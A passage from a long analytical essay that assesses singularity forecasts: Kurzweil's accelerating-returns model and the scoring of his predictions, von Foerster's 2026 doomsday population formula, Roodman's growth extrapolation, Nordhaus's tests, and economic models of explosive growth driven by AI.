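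The class of technological revolutions has its own problems. It contains very few cases, and people remember the revolutions that happened better than the ones that didn't. Armstrong and Sotala describe testing such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still hold. For example, if the Industrial Revolution depended on Protestantism, and Protestantism was a fluke of Martin Luther's life, the regular series that Hanson relies on could easily not have appeared. Armstrong found that Hanson's model conflicted with many plausible views of history like this one. Moore's law did better because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe.

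### The sceptics' motives

Sceptics also have reasons to want their view to be true. In 1950 Alan Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that they cannot. He expected it to appeal especially to intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do. He thought the objection was too weak to need refuting and that its supporters needed consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

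Some sceptics admit that they may be biased. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson writes that emotions and experiences colour his perceptions as much as they colour Kurzweil's. He concludes that people should try to reduce their bias and give reasons that others can refute, not that both views are worthless.

Singularity Utopia is less careful, and suggests that science-fiction writers mock the singularity because its wonders outdo their fiction. This is the genetic fallacy again, since a novelist's envy would not make the singularity any more likely. As in the worked example, if a sceptic would deny the claim whether or not it was true, their denial should leave its probability at 20 percent.

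### How much each claim loses

A yearning for transcendence barely weakens Claim 1, that machines will surpass people. A machine that outdoes every chemist does not make anyone immortal, and the database shows no sign that people predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them. People can also see what machines do without relying on a believer's word. The yearning weakens Claim 2 slightly more, because people rely more on expert opinion to judge a feedback loop, and many of those experts chose their field because they expected it to succeed.

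Claim 3 loses more credibility. People habitually place AI about twenty years away, which is a good reason to distrust any single date, especially one from someone whose career depends on it. A yearning for transcendence probably isn't the cause of this habit. Yearning is more likely to bias Claim 5, since most people want history to end well. An optimist's confidence should therefore count for little unless the optimist explains how people will keep control of the machines.

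Claim 4 loses the most, because people have longed for immortality throughout recorded history and have believed in many methods that didn't work. Intelligent people's belief in uploading should therefore add very little to its probability. In the worked example, the probability would fall from 50 percent back to between 20 and 29 percent. Those numbers are only illustrative. A reasonable starting probability for uploading within the lifetime of people now alive is probably well below 20 percent, because neuroscientists still cannot read a memory from a brain. That estimate doesn't depend on whether people want to live forever.

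## What did Kurzweil predict, and how have his predictions turned out?

We can judge Kurzweil's forecasts without guessing at his motives, because he has published dated predictions since his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), and enough of the dates have passed for other people to check them. He also explains how he derives them from a long trend in the price of computing, a theory of why that trend exists, and two thresholds he expects machines to cross in 2029 and 2045.

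### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) compared how much speed $1,000 bought in 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. He plotted them on a chart where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, were the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

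Kurzweil thinks the trend exists because engineers use each generation of computers to design the next. In his model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. With *a* and *b* as constants, he assumes:

- V = *a*W: computing power is proportional to knowledge.
- dW/dt = *b*V: knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power.

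Combining the two gives dW/dt = *ab*W. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, like money at compound interest, so W and V both double at regular intervals. To make the curve bend upwards, Kurzweil adds N, the amount people spend on computation, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge then grows at the rate *b*NV, as if the bank kept raising the interest rate. The result is double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

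(Kurzweil made a slip in the algebra. The last formula he prints has an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is a much gentler acceleration. The curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential, so the slip doesn't affect his dates.)

Neither kind of growth reaches infinity at a finite date. A bank balance earning compound interest can become enormous, but it is finite on any given day, even if the interest rate rises. Kurzweil agrees, writing that "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

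A different first assumption would produce a real mathematical singularity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If computers also produce all the new knowledge, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and so on, computing power grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite after two years. Kurzweil says in his essay that innovations generally multiply computing power, and calls his additive assumption conservative. He doesn't mention that the assumption he considers more realistic would lead to the infinity he rules out.

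The model also conflicts with the history of chips. It implies that constant spending is enough for steady doubling and that rising spending speeds it up. But according to the economic research Thorstad cites, firms had to keep increasing their effort just to maintain a steady rate of doubling, so each unit of effort must have been adding less than the equations assume.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

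Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2001, he projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and the power of all human brains combined around 2049. He has always said that hardware alone would not be enough, and he allowed some years for researchers to learn the brain's methods and turn them into software.

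*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's predictions that AI will match people in every human ability by 2029 and that by 2045 people will have made themselves a billion times more intelligent by merging with machines.

The second date depends on Kurzweil's choice of a billion as the threshold. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he worked out when the machines built in a single year, for about a trillion dollars, would have a billion times the power of all human intelligence. He expected machines to match all human brains by the early 2030s but decided that this would not be a profound enough change to count as the singularity, though someone else might decide that it would. On his 2001 curve, lowering the threshold to a million brings the date forward by about seven years, and raising it to a trillion delays it by about seven.

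The curve itself continues smoothly through 2045. By its formula, the doubling time for computing power per dollar shortens gradually, from 8.9 months in 2040 to 8.3 months in 2045 and 7.8 months in 2050.

Kevin Kelly, who later proposed the Maes-Garreau law, made a related objection in 2006. He argued that an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so a singularity on it always looks near. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted the mathematics but said that his metaphor, like Eden's, was a black hole's event horizon, not a point of infinity. He also pointed out that smooth growth can have sudden effects. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but the same eightfold growth from 10 million changed the world.

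This is a good answer to Kelly, but it makes 2045 harder to defend. If the singularity comes when the effects of computing become large enough, the date depends on a judgement about those effects, which nobody can make from a chart of prices.

### S-curves and milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth usually follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as room runs out, like a rabbit population in a new habitat. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so even an excellent fit to past data can't show which curve the growth is following.

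Kurzweil had already answered in 2001 that each technology follows an S-curve, but that another takes over when it nears its limit, so the chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential. He said this had happened four times in computing. He thought it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, and that Moore's law would end by 2019.

Kurzweil was right that other advances would keep making computing cheaper as Moore's law weakened, but mostly wrong about which ones. Nearly all computing still runs on silicon. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but much of the recent gain has come from specialised processors that do huge numbers of low-precision calculations at once.

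Modis also objects to how people pick milestones. Kurzweil's most ambitious chart runs from the origin of life to the personal computer, and shows the gaps between major events shrinking steadily. But people know more about recent events and are more impressed by them. A list might have one entry for a hundred million years of early animal life and three for the last century. If the entries thin out in proportion to their distance from the present, they form the straight line on Kurzweil's chart whatever happened. Kurzweil replied to such doubts by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including material that Modis had collected, but this doesn't help if all the compilers have the same bias.

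Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones and preferred the S-curve. He concluded in 2002 that the rate of change had already peaked and that the universe was roughly halfway through its life. Because the same milestones can be used to argue for both this conclusion and Kurzweil's, they are too weak to support either. Kurzweil seems to accept part of this. In his reply to Kelly, he wrote that it would be "utterly invalid" to extend the line on this chart into the future, and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past.

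Horgan found Jonathan Huebner's dates for the peak of innovation kooky. Huebner reached them by counting about 7,200 events in a history of science and technology and dividing by the world's population. Kurzweil dismissed the list as arbitrary, which it was, but lists of milestones are arbitrary too. Dividing by population also makes a big difference, because the population grew almost fivefold between 1873 and 2005, so innovation per person could fall while the total kept rising.

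In 2005, Huebner told *New Scientist* that innovation would fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024. It is hard to find a measure of innovation, even per person, that fell that far.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT *Technology Review* that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain without understanding it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed in time.

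They call the obstacle to understanding the brain a "complexity brake". In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes, they write that the brain's structure is "getting harder" to understand as scientists learn more about it. If each discovery reveals more that needs explaining, progress in understanding the brain slows down, but Kurzweil's forecast requires it to speed up.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book, and argued that software improves as well as hardware. His example was a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster, and algorithms about 43,000 times faster. He also repeated his argument that the genome limits how complex the brain's design can be.

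Allen and Greaves had pointed out that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics. Kurzweil compared it to the gas laws, which hold even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because companies, unlike molecules, act on what they expect. If they stopped expecting a profit from faster chips, the trend would end.

Developments in AI since then have supported Kurzweil's view of the result, but neither side's view of the method. Engineers built large language models without first decoding the brain, an approach closest to the option of starting from scratch. Allen and Greaves may still be right about the brain, whose complexity continues to slow attempts to copy it, but they were wrong to expect that complexity to delay AI.

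### The scorecards

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86 percent. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he thought it likely to come true within the next year or two. He considered this standard fair because the book had arranged its predictions by decade and his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries.

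Some of Kurzweil's ratings of his own predictions are generous. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, and his examples include a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk and noting that new chips contained several processors.

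Other ratings have held up well. Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 million billion operations per second by 2009, and a critic called him "laughably wrong". IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012.

Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the database of AI predictions with Kaj Sotala, wanted outsiders to score Kurzweil's predictions. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results, and *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* describes his method. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to each volunteer in a random order. Nine people made 531 assessments on a five-point scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

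The rules were lenient in some respects. The volunteers gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and did not mark him down for obvious predictions. But they could not interpret ambiguous statements in his favor. A prediction counted as true only if someone reading it in 1999 could have understood it and gained something by believing it.

A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, made 204 assessments of the same predictions under nearly the same rules and judged them more harshly. Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false.

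| Scorer | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% "partially correct" |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Predictions about virtual reality did worst in the 2019 round. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people on the phone would routinely see realistic three-dimensional images of each other, and everyone who assessed this judged it false. One of the best predictions, which was far from obvious in 1999, was that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made.

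### Why the scores differ

Kurzweil and the volunteers disagreed on how many predictions there were. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes an earlier review of the same book, in which Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent in total. He later counted 147, and Armstrong counted 172, so the percentages partly depend on how a reader divides a paragraph into predictions.

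Splitting a prediction into separate claims can raise or lower Kurzweil's score. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. These were two predictions on Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. But if one claim is false and three others depend on it, Kurzweil may count one miss where an outsider counts four. A forecaster who expects computers to get faster can also turn that one idea into many correct predictions about laptops, phones and supercomputers.

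Vague words matter even more. One commenter on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil called something "common" if a shop sold it, and "typical" if it was no surprise to see it. A forecaster who grades his own vague prediction will naturally choose a meaning that came true. The volunteers may have erred the other way, since people who don't follow technology closely can mark something false because they have never heard of it. Nobody tested how often this happened, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 86 percent and 42 percent, because the volunteers came from LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future, whose readers probably follow technology closely.

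Whether 42 percent is a good score depends on what others would have achieved. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance, but he had no way to calculate the score expected by chance for predictions like these. One reader suggested using Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically, as a control group, but nobody seems to have done so. In 1998, McMoneagle had predicted that the average computer of 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory, which was far too low.

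Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good and his own assessment of them very inaccurate. That seems fair for his predictions for 2009, but it is too generous to those for 2019.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's current claims are in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which keeps both 2029 and 2045. (On a page from 2020 marking fifteen years since *The Singularity Is Near*, his library had announced the new book for 2022.)

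| Area | Kurzweil's prediction | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | $1,000 buys the power of one brain around 2023 | Roughly four to eight years behind his curve |
| Machine language and reasoning | An AI can do everything a person can by 2029 | On schedule or ahead in language and mathematics, behind in physical work |
| Nanotechnology | Working robots the size of blood cells by 2030 | None exists outside the laboratory |
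| Brain interfaces | Tiny robots connect the brain to the cloud in the 2030s, without surgery | Surgical implants with about 1,000 electrodes, in small trials |
| Life expectancy | Over 100 by 2019 | 79.0 years in the United States in 2024 |

**Computation.** *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a personal blog post, finds that an Apple desktop costing over $10,000 was about 1,000 times slower than the cheaper machine Kurzweil had expected that year. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Kurzweil's curve assumes the rough calculations that neural networks use, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

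A graphics card makes a better test. Nvidia's RTX 5090 came out in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,100 in 2001 dollars. At best, it does about 3.4 million billion calculations per second at very low precision and about 0.1 million billion at ordinary precision. Kurzweil's formula gives 50 million billion for 2025. The card falls short by a factor of 15 at very low precision, which puts it about four years behind his curve, and by a factor of nearly 500 at ordinary precision, which puts it about eight years behind.

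Kurzweil's later figures also show a shortfall. He writes in the 2024 book that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. His 2001 formula gives an increase of about 220,000 times from 2005 to 2023. Even the 11,200 figure may be too high. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the increase over the same eighteen years would be less than 200-fold. They measured calculations at ordinary precision, which explains part of the difference.

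Kurzweil's predictions have held up best by far in language and reasoning. In 1999 he predicted that AI would reach human level in 2029, which many researchers thought absurdly early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to adopt a persona, as the human 73 percent of the time. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. AI has improved further since then.

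Kurzweil was roughly right about the date, but he was too optimistic about computing prices and expected too much from brain research. He tied machine intelligence to how much computing $1,000 would buy, which grew more slowly than he expected. AI arrived anyway because companies were willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single system.

**Nanotechnology.** In 2001 Kurzweil answered a Nobel laureate who had said on a panel that nobody would see self-replicating machines built at the scale of molecules for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that a hundred years was about right at the current rate of progress, but said that because the rate was doubling every decade, a century of progress would take only 25 years, or until about 2026. Doubling every decade actually gives about 67 years of progress in that time, and the full century takes thirty years. No such machine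 exists. In December 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described tiny robots that can sense, compute and move on their own. They are 0.3 millimetres long, nearly forty times the width of a red blood cell.

**Brain interfaces.** Kurzweil expects brain interfaces in the 2030s to use robots that reach the brain through the bloodstream. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, instead uses a surgical robot to sew its device's threads into the brain. By September 2025 it had implanted the device in twelve people, who can use it to control a computer by thought. The device has a thousand electrodes, which is very few for a brain with some 86 billion neurons. Kurzweil could still be right, since the 2030s have not begun, but the field is taking a different approach from the one he predicted.

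**Life expectancy.** Kurzweil expects that by about 2030 the most diligent people will reach "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds at least a year to their remaining life for every year that passes. American life expectancy rose by about half a year in total between 2009 and 2024. Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that gains in the longest-lived populations had slowed since 1990. These averages show no sign of an approaching breakthrough, though they don't rule out a sudden one.

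Medicine is a serious problem for Kurzweil's theory. In his 2010 review, he said that the law of accelerating returns applies only to information technologies, and that medicine had recently become one. Sequencing a genome has become vastly cheaper. But the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell by half about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even as drug companies' computers kept improving. Either medicine is an information technology and the law has not held there so far, or it isn't one and Kurzweil has no reason to expect exponential progress against death.

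A reader of Armstrong's results remarked that Kurzweil overestimates changes in hardware and biology but is much better at predicting software. Later events have confirmed this. His record therefore supports claim 1 but not claim 4, since uploading and life extension depend on hardware and biology, where he has been too optimistic.

### Reinterpretation and failed prophecy

Kurzweil has never changed his 2029 date, unlike preachers who recalculate the end of the world each time it fails to arrive. But he has stretched the meaning of words, as with the jacket, and extended deadlines by counting late predictions as "essentially correct". He may also have lowered a threshold. In June 2024 he told the *Guardian* that people would expand intelligence "a millionfold by 2045", where he used to say a billionfold. On his 2001 curve, lowering the number while keeping the date amounts to a delay of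 about seven years. He may only have been speaking loosely, but the change shows how easily he could keep the 2045 date almost no matter how far progress falls short.

Some failed prophecies survived when believers, like Kurzweil, kept the year and changed what was supposed to happen in it. When Christ did not return in October 1844, some of William Miller's followers concluded that he had instead entered the inner part of a sanctuary in heaven on the predicted date. They went on to found the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

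But anyone can check a prediction about computers in jackets, unlike a claim about a heavenly sanctuary. Armstrong's volunteers disagreed with Kurzweil using facts available to both sides. Technologies that miss their predicted dates can also still arrive, as the supercomputer and the translating telephone did.

People with no religious aims often make excuses of this kind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who followed the forecasts of 284 political experts for about twenty years, found that experts whose forecasts were wrong often said they had been nearly right, or right about everything except the timing. Kurzweil's self-assessment fits that description well enough that religion isn't needed to explain it.

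Kurzweil can't rescore his bet with Mitch Kapor as easily, because they put up $20,000 in 2002 and agreed on detailed rules. Three judges will each interview every candidate for two hours, which is a far harder test than five minutes of chat. Kurzweil has imagined losing in a film he made, where an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that the money would then go to Kapor's chosen foundation, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct. Kurzweil would have been right that machines could match people in conversation, but Kapor would have been right about the date, which is a separate claim.

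## Do long-run growth statistics point to a singularity?

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on that day, which has now passed, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Kurzweil's exponential curves, by contrast, never reach infinity, and his date for the singularity is still nineteen years away. Von Foerster and his students expected people to be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology had always kept up with the number of people to feed. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* noted that von Foerster made his prediction "not as a mystic does" but with equations.

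### The doomsday formula

The three had collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 is close to 1, so the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until the final date. The formula typically differed from the population estimates by about 7 percent. The final date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so the choice of a particular Friday was not meant seriously.

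| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 billion | 8.3 billion | about 270% |

The formula did well for a while. UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the formula beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says the real population began to fall behind around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The two curves crossed at about that time, so small differences between population estimates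 can explain the disagreement.

The growth rate had started to fall much earlier. It peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), when the formula required only 1.7 percent. That faster growth pushed the population above the formula's prediction, and it stayed above until the mid-1990s. Anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the theory still held for a quarter of a century after growth had started to slow.

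### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

UA.News calls the model exponential, but exponential growth doubles at regular intervals and would not have produced a doomsday. In von Foerster's model the growth rate rises almost in proportion to the population:

- Exponential: dN/dt = *a*N
- Hyperbolic: dN/dt = *a*N² (approximately, in von Foerster's case)

A population twice as large therefore grows at about twice the percentage rate, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, as in Moravec's model of computing power. From 1960, the first doubling would take about 34 years, the next about 17 and the one after that about 8, and all later doublings would happen before the end of 2026.

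Suppose someone in 1960 had instead started from the actual population of 3.0 billion and assumed that it would keep growing at the formula's rate for that year, 1.5 percent. They would have predicted 8.1 billion for November 2026, which is almost right. But this would have been luck, because the real growth rate rose above 2 percent and then fell below 1 percent. A curve can fit the data well even when the assumptions behind its equation are false.

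Von Foerster thought a larger human population would grow faster because people can communicate and cooperate, which would make them better at overcoming nature. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. The weakness in his argument was that faster human growth had come from more children surviving. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that this was due to medicine, sanitation and better food supplies, and that families had not decided to have more babies. Once most children survived, parents had fewer, especially as they moved to cities and gained access to contraception. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

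The 1960 paper proposed keeping the population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half of what it was then, although most countries reached that level without the heavy taxes on large families that the paper mentioned. The forecast was conditional, and the fall in the birth rate meant that its condition wasn't met. This only partly excuses the forecast, because von Foerster and his students also claimed they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

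### Kremer's model of people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a better explanation for hyperbolic growth. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of coming up with a useful idea, and that everyone can then use it. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that for most of history better technology allowed more people to live but did not make them richer. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size. Kremer added that people have fewer children once they become rich enough, so growth could slow down in his model but not in von Foerster's.

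Kremer also compared populations that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. The combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had advanced furthest, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This supports the mechanism better than a smooth line through 24 estimates does, but the comparison covers only a few places, which also differed in their crops and animals.

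Other hyperbolas fitted to similar data give very different dates. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits curves of the form 1/(*a* − *kt*) to the economist Angus Maddison's historical estimates of population and world output. Such a curve becomes infinite when *t* equals *a*/*k*. The paper's values for *a* and *k* put infinite population in about 2044 and infinite output in about 1979, which did not happen.

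*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes economic and population growth together, with output growing roughly as the square of population, but it covers only the years from 1 to 1973 CE. That end date favours the model, because the pattern broke down at about that point. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) finds that recent growth in world output has been settling towards a constant 2.5 percent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

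### Hanson's jumps

Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of exponentials. In a 2000 paper he divided the past two million years into hunting, farming and industry. Each phase grew at a fairly steady rate, roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. If a fourth phase followed the pattern, world output would double in days. Hanson said the evidence for this was weak.

On a hyperbola, growth should always be speeding up, including now, but in Hanson's account it can stay steady for centuries before it jumps. He has also become less impressed by the long record. In *This Too Shall Pass*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares the growth trend with another long-term trend that points to decline, and says it is "clearly wrong" to consider the growth trend the stronger evidence.

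### Roodman's median of 2047

David Roodman, an economist who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to extrapolate the record. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period it rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars.

Roodman explains the acceleration with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, because it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling the technology doubles output again, because every factory can use the same idea, so output rises to four. With four times as much to invest, the next generation can raise each input from two units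 to six. Tripling the inputs raises output ninefold, to 36. The generation after that would raise each input from six to 42 and output to 1,764.

Conventional growth models avoid this by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates that nothing in the economy affects. Roodman points out that these models produce steady growth because their builders assumed it.

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) presents his statistical version, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy and on random shocks that represent events such as plagues. When he fitted the model to the data, he found that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. When the model starts from 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of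 16 years either way. The model puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

A probability that small is a reason to distrust the model, and Roodman does not take it literally. He notes that his range leaves out the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. He also tested the model by fitting it only to earlier data and comparing its predictions with what came next. Growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than predicted, and every data point since 1990 has been lower than predicted. When he added exhaustible natural resources to the model, output shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that a model stops working where it predicts infinity, and that the long-run future is less stable than economists usually assume.

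Another problem is that economists estimate output before 1800 largely by multiplying the population by a few hundred dollars, because most people then lived close to subsistence. The first figure in Roodman's series is 4 million people times $400 each. Most of the economic record therefore repeats the population record, and its good fit adds little independent support. The population figures are uncertain too. Roodman quotes the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admit that some of theirs are guesses.

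Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* explains why growth stopped accelerating. For thousands of years, more output led to more people, who had more ideas. In the late nineteenth century, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, so more output no longer led to more people. Without that link, capital and technology could not keep growth accelerating. The historical curve therefore gives little reason to expect explosive growth while people do the work. The curve becomes relevant again if an economy can turn its output into workers, as it could by building AI systems that do what people do.

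### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate, looked for signs that a growth explosion was already approaching. He built a model in which growth accelerates because cheap computing replaces labour. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations, in which the number of workers stays constant and machines improve by 10 percent a year. The simulation assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines, is 1.25. Ever cheaper machines can take over more and more of production if this number is above 1, but if it is below 1, the work that only people can do limits growth.

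The model implies six trends that should appear in advance:

| What Nordhaus measured | What should happen before a singularity | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It speeds up | Fail: it was slowing |
| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100% | Pass, but slowly |
| Price of capital goods | It falls faster and faster | Fail |
| Capital compared with output | It rises | Fail |
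| Information technology's share of capital | It rises until it dominates | Pass, but slowly |
| Wage growth | It speeds up | Fail |

At the speed Nordhaus observed, the two trends that passed the tests would take about a century to reach the levels the model requires. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes from the tests that there will be no singularity before 2100. That date is less certain than the results of the four failed tests, because it assumes that slow trends will continue at their present speed, while the hypothesis predicts that they will accelerate. The data also come from before companies could buy capable AI.

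Productivity growth has risen since then, but not enough to change the result. Output per hour in the United States grew by between 2 and 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5 percent in the fifteen years before the pandemic. It also grew by roughly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, when firms were adopting the internet, and then slowed again. A similar boom from AI would be good for wages but would not amount to a singularity.

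### Models with machine workers

Economists usually call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments that AI could cause such growth. The main argument concerns the effect of doubling the inputs that investment can increase.

In their model, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter, even though new ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI systems can do all the work, doubling the machines also doubles production, so doubling both machines and research effort multiplies output by about two and a half. That leaves more than twice as much to invest in the next round, and growth accelerates. Today it doesn't, because investment can buy more machines but not more people. Machines and buildings account for only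 about 30 percent of production, so doubling them raises output by about 23 percent. With the productivity gain from doubling research, the total increase is just over 50 percent, too little to keep growth accelerating.

Their second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. They estimate that running the equivalent of a human brain on 2023 hardware would cost about $15,000 a year, if the software were as efficient as the brain. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output, which is an ordinary rate of saving, could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30 percent a year. Both the price and the efficiency are guesses.

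Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by the end of the century at "about even". In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gave it a 30 percent chance, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both estimates are judgements rather than measurements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls both reports useful thought experiments but "limited methodologically".

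Most objections concern bottlenecks. If a drug takes a year to design and nine years to test, AI that designs it in an afternoon shortens the wait by only a tenth. Economists call the general version of this problem a Baumol effect. As some tasks become very cheap, the remaining ones make up more of the cost and limit total output. Regulation, energy and land could also slow growth, and many people may prefer a human nurse or teacher.

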